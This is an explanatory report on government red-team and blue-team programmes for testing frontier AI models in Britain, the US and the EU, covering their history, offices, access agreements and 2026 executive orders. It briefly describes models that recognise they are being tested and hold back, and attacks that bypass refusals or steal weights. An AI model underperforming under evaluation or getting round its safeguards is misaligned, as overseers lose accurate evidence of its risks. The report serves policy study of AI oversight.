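# Government Red-Team and Blue-Team Programmes for AI Assurance

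## What government red teams and blue teams do

A red team attacks a system, with the permission of its owner or of a government, to find weaknesses before a real enemy does. A blue team defends the system by detecting attacks, repairing weaknesses and building protections. Governments now apply this arrangement to artificial intelligence, especially frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Officials, or outsiders they pay, try to get a model to help with a weapon or a cyberattack, or try to break the protections around it. The model's developer can then use the findings to strengthen those protections. The United States and the United Kingdom each have a public office for this work, and the European Union has written testing into law.

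### From war games to computer security

The colours come from *Kriegsspiel*, a tabletop war game by Georg Leopold von Reisswitz and his son that the Prussian army adopted in 1812. Blue pieces stood for Prussia and red for the enemy. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace the convention from this game to the Cold War, when the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government with the Soviet Union as red and the United States as blue.

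The Pentagon later broadened the term "red team" to cover almost any group that an organisation sets up to challenge its own plans. *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003), a review by the Pentagon's outside advisers on the Defense Science Board, called the record "mixed at best". One of the longest-running teams the board found had worked for the Navy since the early 1970s, looking for ways the Soviet Union might threaten American missile submarines. The board credited the team's long life to steady funding, very able staff, access to the details of the submarines, freedom to criticise, and a direct line to a senior official outside the submarine programme who could order changes. Other red teams lost their independence to the bureaucracy, were too far removed from decisions to influence them, barely spoke to the blue team, or leaked information.

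In July 1971 the US Defense Intelligence Agency, which had already tested its own online system extensively, invited teams from other intelligence agencies to attack it. By the end of the exercise in August 1972, those teams controlled the system from a remote terminal, according to Multicians, a history site for the Multics operating system.

The next notable target was Multics itself, then the most secure commercial operating system. The US Air Force wanted to run Secret and Top Secret work on one Multics machine and proposed a project to strengthen it. The manufacturer, Honeywell, at first declined because it considered Multics secure enough already, so the Air Force looked for evidence that it wasn't. *Thirty Years Later* (Karger and Schell, 2002) describes how the two, then young officers, attacked Multics using less than half of one person's time. They aimed to find one flaw each in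 the hardware, the software and the operating procedures. They practised on a machine at an Air Force laboratory, then attacked the one at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and reached the password file. They also planted a harmless trap door (a hidden way in) in the development system, and Honeywell unknowingly shipped it to the Pentagon. Nobody found it until about a year after the officers had published a report that hinted at it. Honeywell then built the improvements, and the hardened Multics earned a formal government security rating in 1985.

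Governments now want roughly that sequence of attack, repair and independent rating for AI. But the 1974 report also warned that a team of expert attackers can show that vulnerabilities exist but not that none remain.

### Definitions, old and new

US government usage still follows the security tradition. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines a *red team* as people "authorized and organized to emulate a potential adversary's attack" to show defenders what works. It gives *blue team* two meanings: a group that defends a network during an exercise while a neutral "white team" referees, or a group that reviews a customer's network and recommends repairs, often before any red team arrives. AI work is closer to the second meaning. The defenders are mostly the developer's own engineers, and much of what they build is safeguards, meaning anything that stops a model from giving dangerous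 help, such as trained refusals, filters on questions and answers, or account monitoring.

The US government adopted a looser definition of red-teaming for AI. The Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* (October 2023) defined it as a "structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities" in AI, usually carried out under controlled conditions with the developer's help. The flaws could include discriminatory answers or merely unexpected behaviour. As the Center for Cybersecurity Policy pointed out, this definition goes well beyond security and does not strictly require anyone to attack anything. A developer could therefore truthfully report red-teaming after either a week of scripted questions or months of skilled attacks.

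President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, as the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025) records. NIST's glossary still has the core wording of the order's definition in its entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming*, which now cites one of NIST's own publications as the source.

Red-teaming findings serve the wider aim of AI assurance, which the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* describes as ways to measure, evaluate and communicate how trustworthy an AI system is. Developers, the firms that deploy their systems and outside specialists can all do this, though the roadmap gives outsiders a particular role in independent verification. For government testing, it is more useful to define assurance more strictly, as evidence that an AI system is as safe and secure as claimed and that someone other than the developer can check. A red team's failure to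 break a model counts as such evidence only if a reader can learn how long the team tried, how skilled it was and what access it had.

### Three targets

To assess a model's safety, a red team may test the model's dangerous abilities, its safeguards, or the security of the company that holds it. Each calls for a different attack. The Biden administration made much the same distinctions in its order. It told the Commerce Department to collect companies' red-team results and the measures they took in response, and to ask separately how they protected their model weights, the numerical parameters that make up the model. It also classed a model as potentially dangerous based on what it could do, even if it had safeguards meant to keep users from those abilities.

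A test of dangerous abilities measures what a model could help someone do without its safeguards. Testers therefore prefer that the developer supply a reduced-safeguard model, a version with some or all of the protections removed. For example, a model that refuses every question about growing a dangerous virus would pass a test of its safeguards, but it would still fail the test of abilities if it could guide a novice through the work step by step once the refusals were removed.

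A safeguard test measures how much effort it takes to get dangerous help from the product as sold. A model can fail this test badly and still pass a test of dangerous abilities. For example, a teenager might talk a small model out of its refusals in five minutes but get nothing of use, because the model can provide no more virology than a school textbook.

A red team can test the company's own security, rather than the model's outputs, by trying to steal the weights or tamper with the training. Other testers already stage similar attacks on banks and nuclear plants. Even a company with excellent safeguards around a capable model could lose the weights to a thief with a contractor's password. The thief could then run the copy on private machines, without the company's filters or account monitoring, and train it to stop refusing requests.

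The result on abilities shows how much the results on safeguards and security matter. Weaknesses in either matter little while a model can do little harm. Once it can do serious harm, safeguards and security are most of what prevents it, and a good score on one does not make up for a bad score on the other.

Few teams cover all of this. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) compared 99 papers on AI red teams with 69 on conventional cyber red teams. None of the cyber papers reported an attack on an AI component. All of the AI papers did, but none reported the scanning and vulnerability analysis that an ordinary intruder would start with. Published papers are an imperfect guide to practice, and sorting them by label makes some of this difference inevitable. Still, the difference is consistent with Majumdar and colleagues' complaint that AI red teams concentrate on the model and neglect the organisation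 and software around it.

### The case for government testers, and against

One argument for government involvement is that governments have secret knowledge that testers need. To judge whether a model's answer about a weapon is correct, and whether it tells an attacker anything new, a tester has to know how the weapon works, and states classify much of that information. Officials may also know what hostile groups are trying to build and where they are stuck. The Biden administration accordingly directed the Energy Department, home of the US nuclear weapons laboratories, to build tools to test models for nuclear, chemical and biological threats. The argument seems strongest for nuclear weapons. It is weaker for biology and software, where universities and companies have much of the expertise.

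Developers also have a commercial interest in good results. This need not involve bad faith, and Honeywell may well have believed that Multics was secure enough. But after the Air Force showed that it wasn't, the company issued a press release falsely stating that all the problems were fixed and that the Air Force now "certified" the system. A buyer who read only the release would have believed the opposite of what the Air Force found.

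A developer that releases a dangerous model risks lawsuits and lost sales, but if the model contributed to an epidemic or a power cut, most of the harm would fall on people who never bought the product. A company that weighs only its own losses will therefore test less than the public would want.

These arguments support different institutions. Testing that relies on secret knowledge requires testers with security clearances. The developer's commercial interest is a reason to use testers it does not pay or control, but they could be private. The harm to bystanders is a reason for a public body to set the standard, but not necessarily to run the tests.

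Sceptics' first concern is staffing, because people who can attack a frontier model well are scarce and companies can pay them more than a ministry can. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, described the US testing office as tiny and without a permanent leader. A weak red team may be worse than none if its approval reassures people. Two decades earlier, the Defense Science Board had listed the same fault, that red teams had too few resources to give blue teams an interesting challenge.

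Testing can also delay a release, which costs the developer sales and can keep a useful tool from defenders as well as attackers. Leaks are another risk, since a testing office may hold models with reduced safeguards and a list of working attacks, which makes it a target.

Political pressure is the hardest objection to answer. Staff at the US office were asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Earlier in the year, Hsiao's *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (2026) relayed an account that the administration had told the testers to stop publishing on the abilities of leading models. Both stories rest on unnamed sources, and neither establishes that anyone altered a test result. But outsiders have no way to find out when an office answers to politicians and publishes little. Money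 and planning can ease a shortage of staff or a long queue, but political pressure comes with the official authority and secrecy that make a government tester worth having.

### The cycle from access to decision

Majumdar and colleagues argue that red-teaming is "performative" unless the organisation tracks the flaws found, ranks them by risk, fixes them and checks that the fixes have not caused new problems. The full cycle for government testing has six steps.

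| Step | What happens | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The testers receive the model, sometimes with reduced safeguards, or permission to attack the company's systems | The developer, by agreement or under legal duty |
| Test | The red team attacks one or more of the three targets | Government staff, or outside testers they pay |
| Finding | The testers confirm that a weakness is real and judge how serious it is | The red team, with weapons or security specialists |
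| Repair | Defenders fix the weakness, and the red team tries again | The developer's blue team, or the owners of other affected software |
| Disclosure | Results go to the developer, other agencies, allies or the public | The testing office and the developer, within limits that the government sets |
| Decision | The model goes out, waits, or goes only to selected users | The developer under a voluntary scheme; a regulator where the law gives it the power |

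Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, shows how one government fills these roles for cyber risks. Developers may ask whether a new model is a "covered frontier model", one whose hacking abilities pass a classified threshold. If it is, they may give the government access for up to 30 days before it goes to "trusted partners", organisations chosen to receive it before general release. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* reports that the terms include protections against leaks and insiders, and that officials may share their assessments with developers. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) helps set the threshold and makes the final decision on whether each model passes it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that this leaves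 nobody outside to catch mistakes. It proposes that government-funded research centres, which do not depend on developers' money, check the work, and concedes that this would add time and cost. Because the scheme is voluntary, developers decide what to do after the assessment.

Repairs under this order extend beyond the model to other software. According to the House Republican Policy Committee's (2026) summary, the Treasury is to set up a clearinghouse that confirms software flaws, ranks them and coordinates the distribution of patches. If a model can break into the software that rural hospitals use, the developer can train the model to refuse, and the software's makers can fix the flaw. Fixing the flaw also helps protect the hospitals from attackers who use a different model.

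Testers usually wait until a flaw is fixed before publishing an attack, because criminals could use one that still works. Governments can use that reason to justify much broader secrecy. The White House finalised its voluntary testing framework in August 2026 but had not released it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared the next month. Karger and Schell encountered similar secrecy in the 1970s, when managers of computer systems that testers had broken into tried to keep the details quiet. The two thought this did nothing to stop a skilled attacker and delayed the people trying to work out a proper fix.

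## The offices that test AI for governments

Britain and the United States launched the first government offices for testing advanced AI in the same week of November 2023. Neither country passed a law to create its office, so politicians have been able to rename and redirect both. The British office now has far more money than the American one, which shares its work with intelligence and nuclear agencies. The European Union has given the job of testing AI to a regulator.

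### The British institute

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) began with a 2023 meeting at 10 Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak recalled in The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that the pace of AI had surprised even the executives, and said companies "can't be left to mark their own homework." His government first formed a taskforce under Ian Hogarth, a technology investor. In November 2023, at a summit of world leaders at Bletchley Park, Sunak announced its successor, then called the AI Safety Institute.

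The institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). It has no legal power to make a company hand over a model, and *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that only legislation could change this.

In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. His statement, reproduced in UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), stressed national security and protecting citizens from crime. The government said the institute would not work on bias or free speech, and it added a team on criminal misuse. The institute's emphasis seems to have changed more than its work, since it had tested for cyber, chemical and biological risks from the start. Its later job advertisement, *Head of Business Operations*, lists those risks along with fraud and loss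 of control, meaning AI systems that people can no longer direct or stop. The institute also studies how chatbots influence people's views.

Some harms fall outside that list. In May 2026 the MP Anneliese Dodds told the House of Commons that the institute's pre-release analysis had not stopped Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, from producing over 3 million sexualised images. The minister replied that a number of these images were already illegal, according to Westminster Brief. The institute was looking mainly for security risks and could not have blocked the release anyway, so it would be unfair to call this a failed test. But people who hear that the government has tested a model may well assume that the government has approved it.

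The AI Security Institute's *About* page gives its budget as £66 million a year. The institute also has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing facilities. The government's June 2025 spending plan set aside £240 million for the institute, Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported. In October 2026, the Treasury promised another £120 million, but HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) does not state the period this covers. Spread over three years, for example, the money would raise the annual budget to about £106 million.

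The same package paid for defensive work outside the institute, including £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats and £70 million for a centre that will look for weaknesses in the computer systems of critical infrastructure.

Testers need money partly because thorough tests use a lot of computing. In July 2026 UK AISI warned that low-budget tests can understate a model's cyber abilities and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive" (MLex, *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns*, 2026). A model that fails to break into a network in a hundred attempts might succeed within ten thousand, but a tester who can afford only a hundred would report that the network was safe from it.

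### How Britain hired its testers

In its annual report, DSIT (2026) said the institute had more than 100 technical staff and had tested more than 30 advanced models. That staff count excludes policy and operations staff, so the New York Times' figure of roughly 100 employees is probably low.

The usual civil service hiring process did not suit the people the institute wanted, so in 2024 it took the problem to the Civil Service Commission, which regulates government hiring. The Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) explains that these people were among the most heavily recruited in their fields and had settled expectations about how employers should recruit them. Temporary posts were one way around the normal rules. The Commission's list of exceptions to those rules (Civil Service Commission, 2025) includes a 24-month appointment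 for the institute's Head of Testing.

Below the senior leadership, pay goes up to £145,000 a year. That is high for a civil servant, but many of the staff turned down packages worth millions at AI companies, according to The New York Times. Some people call the job a government "tour of duty". The approach has worked so far in attracting staff, including a young American recruited to lead one of the institute's red teams. But short appointments mean the institute loses experience quickly. Someone who spends a year learning how one developer's filters behave may have only a year left to use that knowledge.

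### The American centre and its three names

The Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute inside NIST while the Biden administration was carrying out its 2023 executive order on AI. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Lutnick complained that others had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, but he kept the voluntary testing of models for cyber, biological and chemical risks. He also told the centre to look for back doors in foreign models and to oppose foreign rules he considered a burden on American companies.

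The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave CAISI additional work. The centre was to test frontier models for national security risks alongside developers and agencies with relevant expertise, assess the danger of using adversaries' AI in critical infrastructure, and examine Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points. The same small office therefore had to check both whether a chatbot could help someone make a nerve agent and how it answered questions about Tiananmen Square, two tasks with little in common.

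By October 2026 the centre had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. According to the Associated Press story in ABC News, the centre was allocated $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the UK institute's budget. The comparison is roughly right, since the UK institute's £66 million is about $88 million at the exchange rate the New York Times used. OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

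The American centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. That is a lot for a centre with few resources, but the figure isn't directly comparable with the 30 or more models that DSIT counted, because testers can evaluate one model several times. Neither number measures how thorough the testing was. If a thorough evaluation cost $250,000 in computing, 40 of them would use up the centre's whole budget for a year, leaving nothing for salaries.

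### How Washington divides the work

The $10 million covers only the Commerce centre, and some of the most important American expertise is in other agencies. In October 2024, President Biden divided the work in National Security Memorandum 25. He made the AI Safety Institute the main contact for companies willing to have their models tested and told it to test at least two frontier models before release. He told the NSA to develop classified tests of cyber abilities through its AI Security Center, and the Energy Department to do the same for nuclear and radiological risks. Several agencies shared the work on chemical and biological risks.

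The next month, the institute set up the TRAINS Taskforce (short for Testing Risks of AI for National Security) to connect these agencies. The first members came from:

- the Defense Department, including the NSA
- the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories
- the Department of Homeland Security, including CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency
- the National Institutes of Health

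The taskforce gives Commerce staff access to knowledge they lack. A tester might get a model to explain how to shape a uranium component but not know whether the measurements were right. A weapons scientist at a national laboratory would know, but might not be allowed to explain why outside a secure room. The centre's agreements with developers therefore support testing in classified settings. NIST says that evaluators from across the government may take part in the testing and that they regularly give feedback through TRAINS.

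Trump rescinded Biden's memorandum on 5 June 2026 and issued a replacement, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a shift in priority from cautious governance to fast adoption. That seems fair, since Trump's main aim is to get the best commercial models to soldiers and intelligence officers quickly. Most of the testing he asks for concerns systems that the government itself will use, and the NSA, the Pentagon and the intelligence director had 120 days to submit standard methods for this testing. Trump also wants an AI test range for national security work.

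In one provision, Trump told the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the intelligence director and the NSA's AI Security Center to form partnerships with willing developers to protect the developers' most advanced technology. The partnerships may include joint red-team exercises, help with vetting staff and shared intelligence about threats.

Trump's published memorandum does not mention the Commerce Department. It also does not assign anyone to test commercial models for nuclear risks, although Biden had done so. Trump ordered a classified annex that may cover the subject. Based on the public record, the Energy Department now seems to take part in such tests by cooperating through TRAINS rather than on a presidential instruction.

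Three days earlier, Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which shifted the balance on cyber towards the NSA. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), puts the Treasury, the Pentagon (through the NSA) and Homeland Security (through CISA) in charge of designing the scheme and requires them only to consult Commerce. The NSA director decides what counts as a covered frontier model, and Commerce is not on the list of those to consult on that decision.

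A developer whose new model is good at both virology and hacking may therefore have to deal with Commerce about the virology and the NSA about the hacking. The NSA's far greater knowledge of cyberattacks is a good reason for this split. But the arrangement leaves the civilian office that has evaluated dozens of commercial models with little formal say over one of the most pressing risks.

### The Super Intelligence Force

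On 4 October 2026 Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate the federal government's work on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. According to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), the other members include Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

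Nothing in the announcement suggests that the force will test models itself. Trump said the force would reach out to AI companies, consumers, religious organisations and the operators of critical infrastructure, among others. None of the four named officials runs a testing office, although Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies and Michael works for the department that includes the NSA.

Geller (2026) reported in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that CISA is missing. This is odd, because CISA's job is to help operators of critical infrastructure defend their networks. A water company that found its control software open to attack by a new model would ordinarily turn to CISA, and under Trump's own June order the agency is supposed to help such companies get defensive tools.

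CISA may not have been able to do much more. IANS's *CISA Moving Quickly to Implement New AI Executive Order* (2026) describes an agency already weakened by aggressive funding cuts and staff losses. Lisa Perdelwitz, a member of the consultancy's faculty, worried that CISA could no longer build programmes that were effective "rather than simply administratively complete". The United States could end up with a stronger red team at the NSA but a weaker blue team for the hospitals and utilities that need one.

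### The European AI Office

The European Commission established its AI Office in early 2024. The office's duties include enforcing the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which gives it the legal power to evaluate a model without the developer's agreement, a power the British and American civilian testers lack.

The European Commission said in 2025 that its AI Office had more than 125 staff, but only one of the office's units, the one for AI safety, is responsible for testing models. Other units write guidance, fund research or encourage businesses to use AI. The Commission has planned to hire contractors for some of the technical work.

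Recruitment is probably harder in Brussels than in London. EU institutions generally hire only citizens of member states, which excludes many of the people who have worked at leading American and British developers. The office may also struggle to offer the sense of a short, unusual mission that has attracted people to UK AISI, because much of its work is ordinary regulation.

| Office | Basis | Staff | Annual budget | Main risks |
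|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Part of a government department, without its own statute | More than 100 technical staff | £66 million before the extra £120 million | Cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, crime, loss of control |
| CAISSI (US) | Created by the Commerce Department | "Tiny", according to ABC News | $10 million | Cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, foreign models |
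| NSA AI Security Center (US) | Part of an intelligence agency, with tasks set by the president | Not public | Not public | Cyberattacks, theft of AI technology |
| EU AI Office | The AI Act and a Commission decision | More than 125 in 2025, most of them not testers | Part of the Commission's budget | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, manipulation |

### The international network

Other governments have copied the British model, often with British help. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar bodies in ten other countries. In November 2024 the existing institutes held the first meeting of an international network in San Francisco. The founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China and India were not founding members, but both have since formed their own institutes. In December 2025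 the network, too, dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

Its members have run several joint tests, mainly to find out whether different countries would get the same results. For the first, in 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had already released for anyone to download. They looked at its general knowledge, its performance in several languages and its tendency to make things up when summarising a text. They found that small differences in how each institute set up a test could change the score.

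Singapore led the next exercise, in which the institutes put more than 6,000 translated prompts to two open models in ten languages, including French and Telugu. Some were requests for help with crimes or attempts to get around the models' refusals. The strength of the safeguards varied by language. The reliability of using another AI model to grade the answers also varied, so the testers still needed people who could read the answers.

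A third exercise, in 2025, covered AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led the work on cyberattacks. The participants focused on problems with the tests rather than on the models' scores, because methods for testing agents were still new.

These exercises were useful groundwork, but they did not amount to an international red team. The first two used models that were already public, so no government learned about a danger before release. Sharing tools may have mattered more. UK AISI gives away Inspect, its software for running evaluations, and several other national institutes use it, including the American one. Institutes that run the same test in the same software are more likely to work out why their results differ.

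### What scientists, spies and regulators can each do

A civilian science agency can publish its methods, let universities repeat its tests, admit its mistakes and warn the public. On 30 November 2026 UK AISI published its directors' message to the head of the government, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). The institute said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). An intelligence agency could have given the prime minister the same warning, but probably not publicly.

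This advantage depends on the government letting the agency speak publicly. UK AISI already keeps much of its research private, and the American centre has stopped publishing its reports.

An intelligence agency can use its secret knowledge of attackers when it tests a model. If a new model solves the problem that has been holding back a foreign intelligence service, NSA staff can recognise the danger in an answer that would look routine to a civilian tester. However, outsiders cannot check their judgement. The NSA also breaks into foreign computer systems, so it may see a model that is very good at hacking as a useful tool as well as a threat.

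If UK AISI finds a serious weakness and the company refuses to fix it, the institute can complain to ministers and perhaps to the public. The European Commission is a regulator and can act without the developer's permission. It can demand documents, order changes and impose fines, so developers have reason to be more guarded with it. A company might let a friendly scientist test an unfinished model with its safeguards removed, but hesitate to show the same model to an office that could use the results in a case against the company. The Commission can insist on access, but it still needs staff who know what to ask for and can recognise a dangerous result.

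## How a government tester gets access to a model

Testers at UK AISI and the US Commerce Department cannot order a developer to hand over a model, so they must agree with each company on what they will see and for how long. Those terms limit what a test can show. With a customer account, a tester can check whether a model's refusals can be bypassed. Learning what the model could do without those refusals, or what the company's own engineers already use it for, requires much more access.

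### Levels of access

The lowest level of access is the public product. A tester with an ordinary account faces the same filters and account checks as a criminal, so this is the right setting for testing safeguards. But the developer may close the account of a tester who keeps asking about nerve agents, and the public already has the model by the time this testing starts.

With a private interface, the developer connects the testers to an unreleased model, raises the limit on how many questions they can ask and keeps their accounts open. The testers still see only their questions and the model's answers, but they can make thousands of automated attempts and calculate an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that achieve their goal under stated conditions.

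A reduced-safeguard model lets testers work out how much the safeguards contribute. Suppose a model completes 60 of 100 hacking tasks without its safeguards and 2 with them. The safeguards are blocking nearly all the dangerous help, and a criminal who got round them would gain a great deal. If the model completed only 3 tasks without safeguards, the criminal would gain very little by getting round them.

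Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers may show customers only a summary. Testers who can read the full text may learn that a model recognised that it was being tested and held back, or that it reached a correct answer by luck. This evidence is not conclusive, because the written reasoning can leave out what led to the answer.

Testers with the weights can retrain the model as someone who stole it would, examine the calculations inside it, and compute which changes to a question are most likely to get past a refusal. Testers can also learn from company documents and staff what they could not learn by questioning the model, such as what went into its training, what the developer's own tests found and which internal systems the model already runs.

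Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued for deeper access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. They call access through questions and answers alone "black-box", and access to the weights and inner calculations "white-box". A black-box tester can try only a tiny fraction of the possible questions, and so may miss failures that someone with the weights could find by calculation. The tester also struggles to tell which part of a system produced a result. If a chatbot refuses a question about explosives, the model may have refused, or a separate filter may have caught the question. The difference matters because an attacker who stole the weights could run the model without the filter.

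This argument for deep access applies mainly when testers find no weaknesses. As with Multics, a successful attack proves that a weakness exists, whatever access the testers had. But after a failed attack, testers still don't know whether a little retraining or a cleverer question would have worked.

Casper and colleagues argue that testers don't need their own copy of a model's weights. The developer can keep the weights on its own machines and let testers run their tools remotely, or have them work in its offices. Neither arrangement creates another copy for thieves to target, which is a reasonable concern for developers.

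### The American agreements

The US AI Safety Institute, as the Commerce Department's centre was then called, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* described them as the first of their kind between the US government and the industry. According to MeriTalk, each company signed a memorandum of understanding that gave the institute access to major new models before and after release, and the institute planned to work with its British counterpart on feedback to the companies. The memoranda were not legally binding, according to Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*.

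Access after release is useful because developers keep changing their products. A developer might loosen a filter that annoyed customers, or give a chatbot the ability to run code a month after launch, and a pre-launch test would cover neither change.

According to NIST (2025), the American centre and UK AISI had together examined OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems under these agreements by September 2025, and both companies had described concrete security improvements that followed.

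The Trump administration kept the two agreements but renegotiated them to fit Commerce Secretary Lutnick's instructions and the AI Action Plan. The public does not know which terms changed. A spokesperson said only that the agreements "reflect updated MOUs", according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. NIST now says one purpose of the agreements is to help the government understand "the state of international AI competition", which has little to do with whether a model is safe.

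On 5 May 2026 the centre, by then called CAISI, added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Microsoft said it would work with government scientists to test its systems "in ways that probe unexpected behaviors" and to develop shared datasets and procedures (Insurance Journal, *Microsoft, Google and xAI to Give Government Early Access to AI Models*, 2026). This sounds more like joint research than an inspection, which is probably why companies agree to it.

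NIST says developers "frequently" give CAISI models with reduced or no safeguards. Presumably they do not always do so, so knowing only that CAISI evaluated a model is not enough to tell whether the version its staff received had its safeguards reduced or removed.

The agreements also allow for testing in classified settings, which is hard to arrange. Either the company puts a copy of the model on a secure government network, which exposes its weights, or the government sends its secret test questions to a machine that the company controls. CAISI has signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that builds software for such problems. According to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*, the agreement is meant to allow rigorous tests even when the model or the questions must stay confidential.

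NIST's announcement of the May agreements leaves out much of what is needed to judge them. It contains no minimum number of days and no commitment to submit every new model, and it does not mention the weights, the written reasoning, or what happens if the company alters a model after the test. NIST says the drafters left the agreements flexible so that the parties could respond quickly to advances in AI, but that flexibility would presumably also let a company offer less.

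### Executive Order 14409, step by step

Section 3 of the June 2026 order set up a separate procedure for models with strong hacking abilities. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA had 60 days to develop a classified benchmark (a standard set of tests) and set the score at which a model counts as a covered frontier model. Under the order, they share assessments with developers "as appropriate".

The NSA director then decides which models pass the threshold, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and CISA. Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, objected that a developer cannot decline this label. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that he called the test "a classified benchmark you can’t see or contest" and said that only the next step, handing over access, was optional. Koopman is right that a developer has no obvious way to challenge the result.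 But the NSA can hardly run its benchmark on an unreleased model without the developer's help, so a company that does not cooperate may avoid the label until it releases the model.

Once a model has the label, its developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". A developer that offered only three days would still be following the order. The period ends when the trusted partners get the model, which may be before the public does. If the public release comes a month later, government testers could keep working during that month with the developer's agreement.

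The government and the developer choose the trusted partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure, among others, can prepare their defences. In practice, the government seems to have had more say. In June, White House officials asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model at first to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. The next month, The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* relayed a CNBC report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's partner lists would need explicit government approval. A White House official replied that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases" and that participation is voluntary.

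The section ends by ruling out its use to authorise a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. That limit applies only to this section, and the government kept its other powers. Ten days after publishing the order, it used one of them, export controls, against Anthropic. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* reports that the directive came three days after Anthropic launched its Fable 5 model and followed a disagreement over a possible way round the model's refusals. The directive effectively took Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5, off the market until Anthropic had worked with officials to strengthen the models' security (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). This may affect whether other developers volunteer their models.

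When the White House withheld its finished framework in August, an official explained that "just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them", Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported. Most of what outsiders know comes from people who attended or heard about the briefings. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), the framework:

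- covers only closed models, whose weights the developer keeps to itself
- requires high-security storage and detailed logs of who uses a model
- limits employees' access during the 30 days, though whether this means the company's employees or the government's is unclear
- spreads the review among several officials instead of giving it to one office

The framework also does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or a national security risk, although it covers only models that meet both conditions. The White House did not immediately say what the tests would measure or how officials would report the results, according to *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026).

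Later that month the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference that the agency wanted "access to all the models" and would use it. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* noted that "access" could mean several things, from using a company's ordinary service to running a copy inside a government network. Kosiba did not name any company or say whether the NSA had received an unreleased model. His remark shows that the agency wants models, including for its own work, but not that the testing scheme was running.

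### The dispute over 90, 30 or 14 days

An earlier draft of the order would have allowed up to 90 days. President Trump was due to sign it on 21 May 2026 but cancelled the event hours beforehand. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, had argued that companies were already cooperating, that a federal review could slow them down and help China, and that a voluntary scheme might later become compulsory. Trump told reporters that he did not want to get in the way of America's lead. Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, which published the draft, also mentions another explanation, that the top chief executives could not attend the ceremony.

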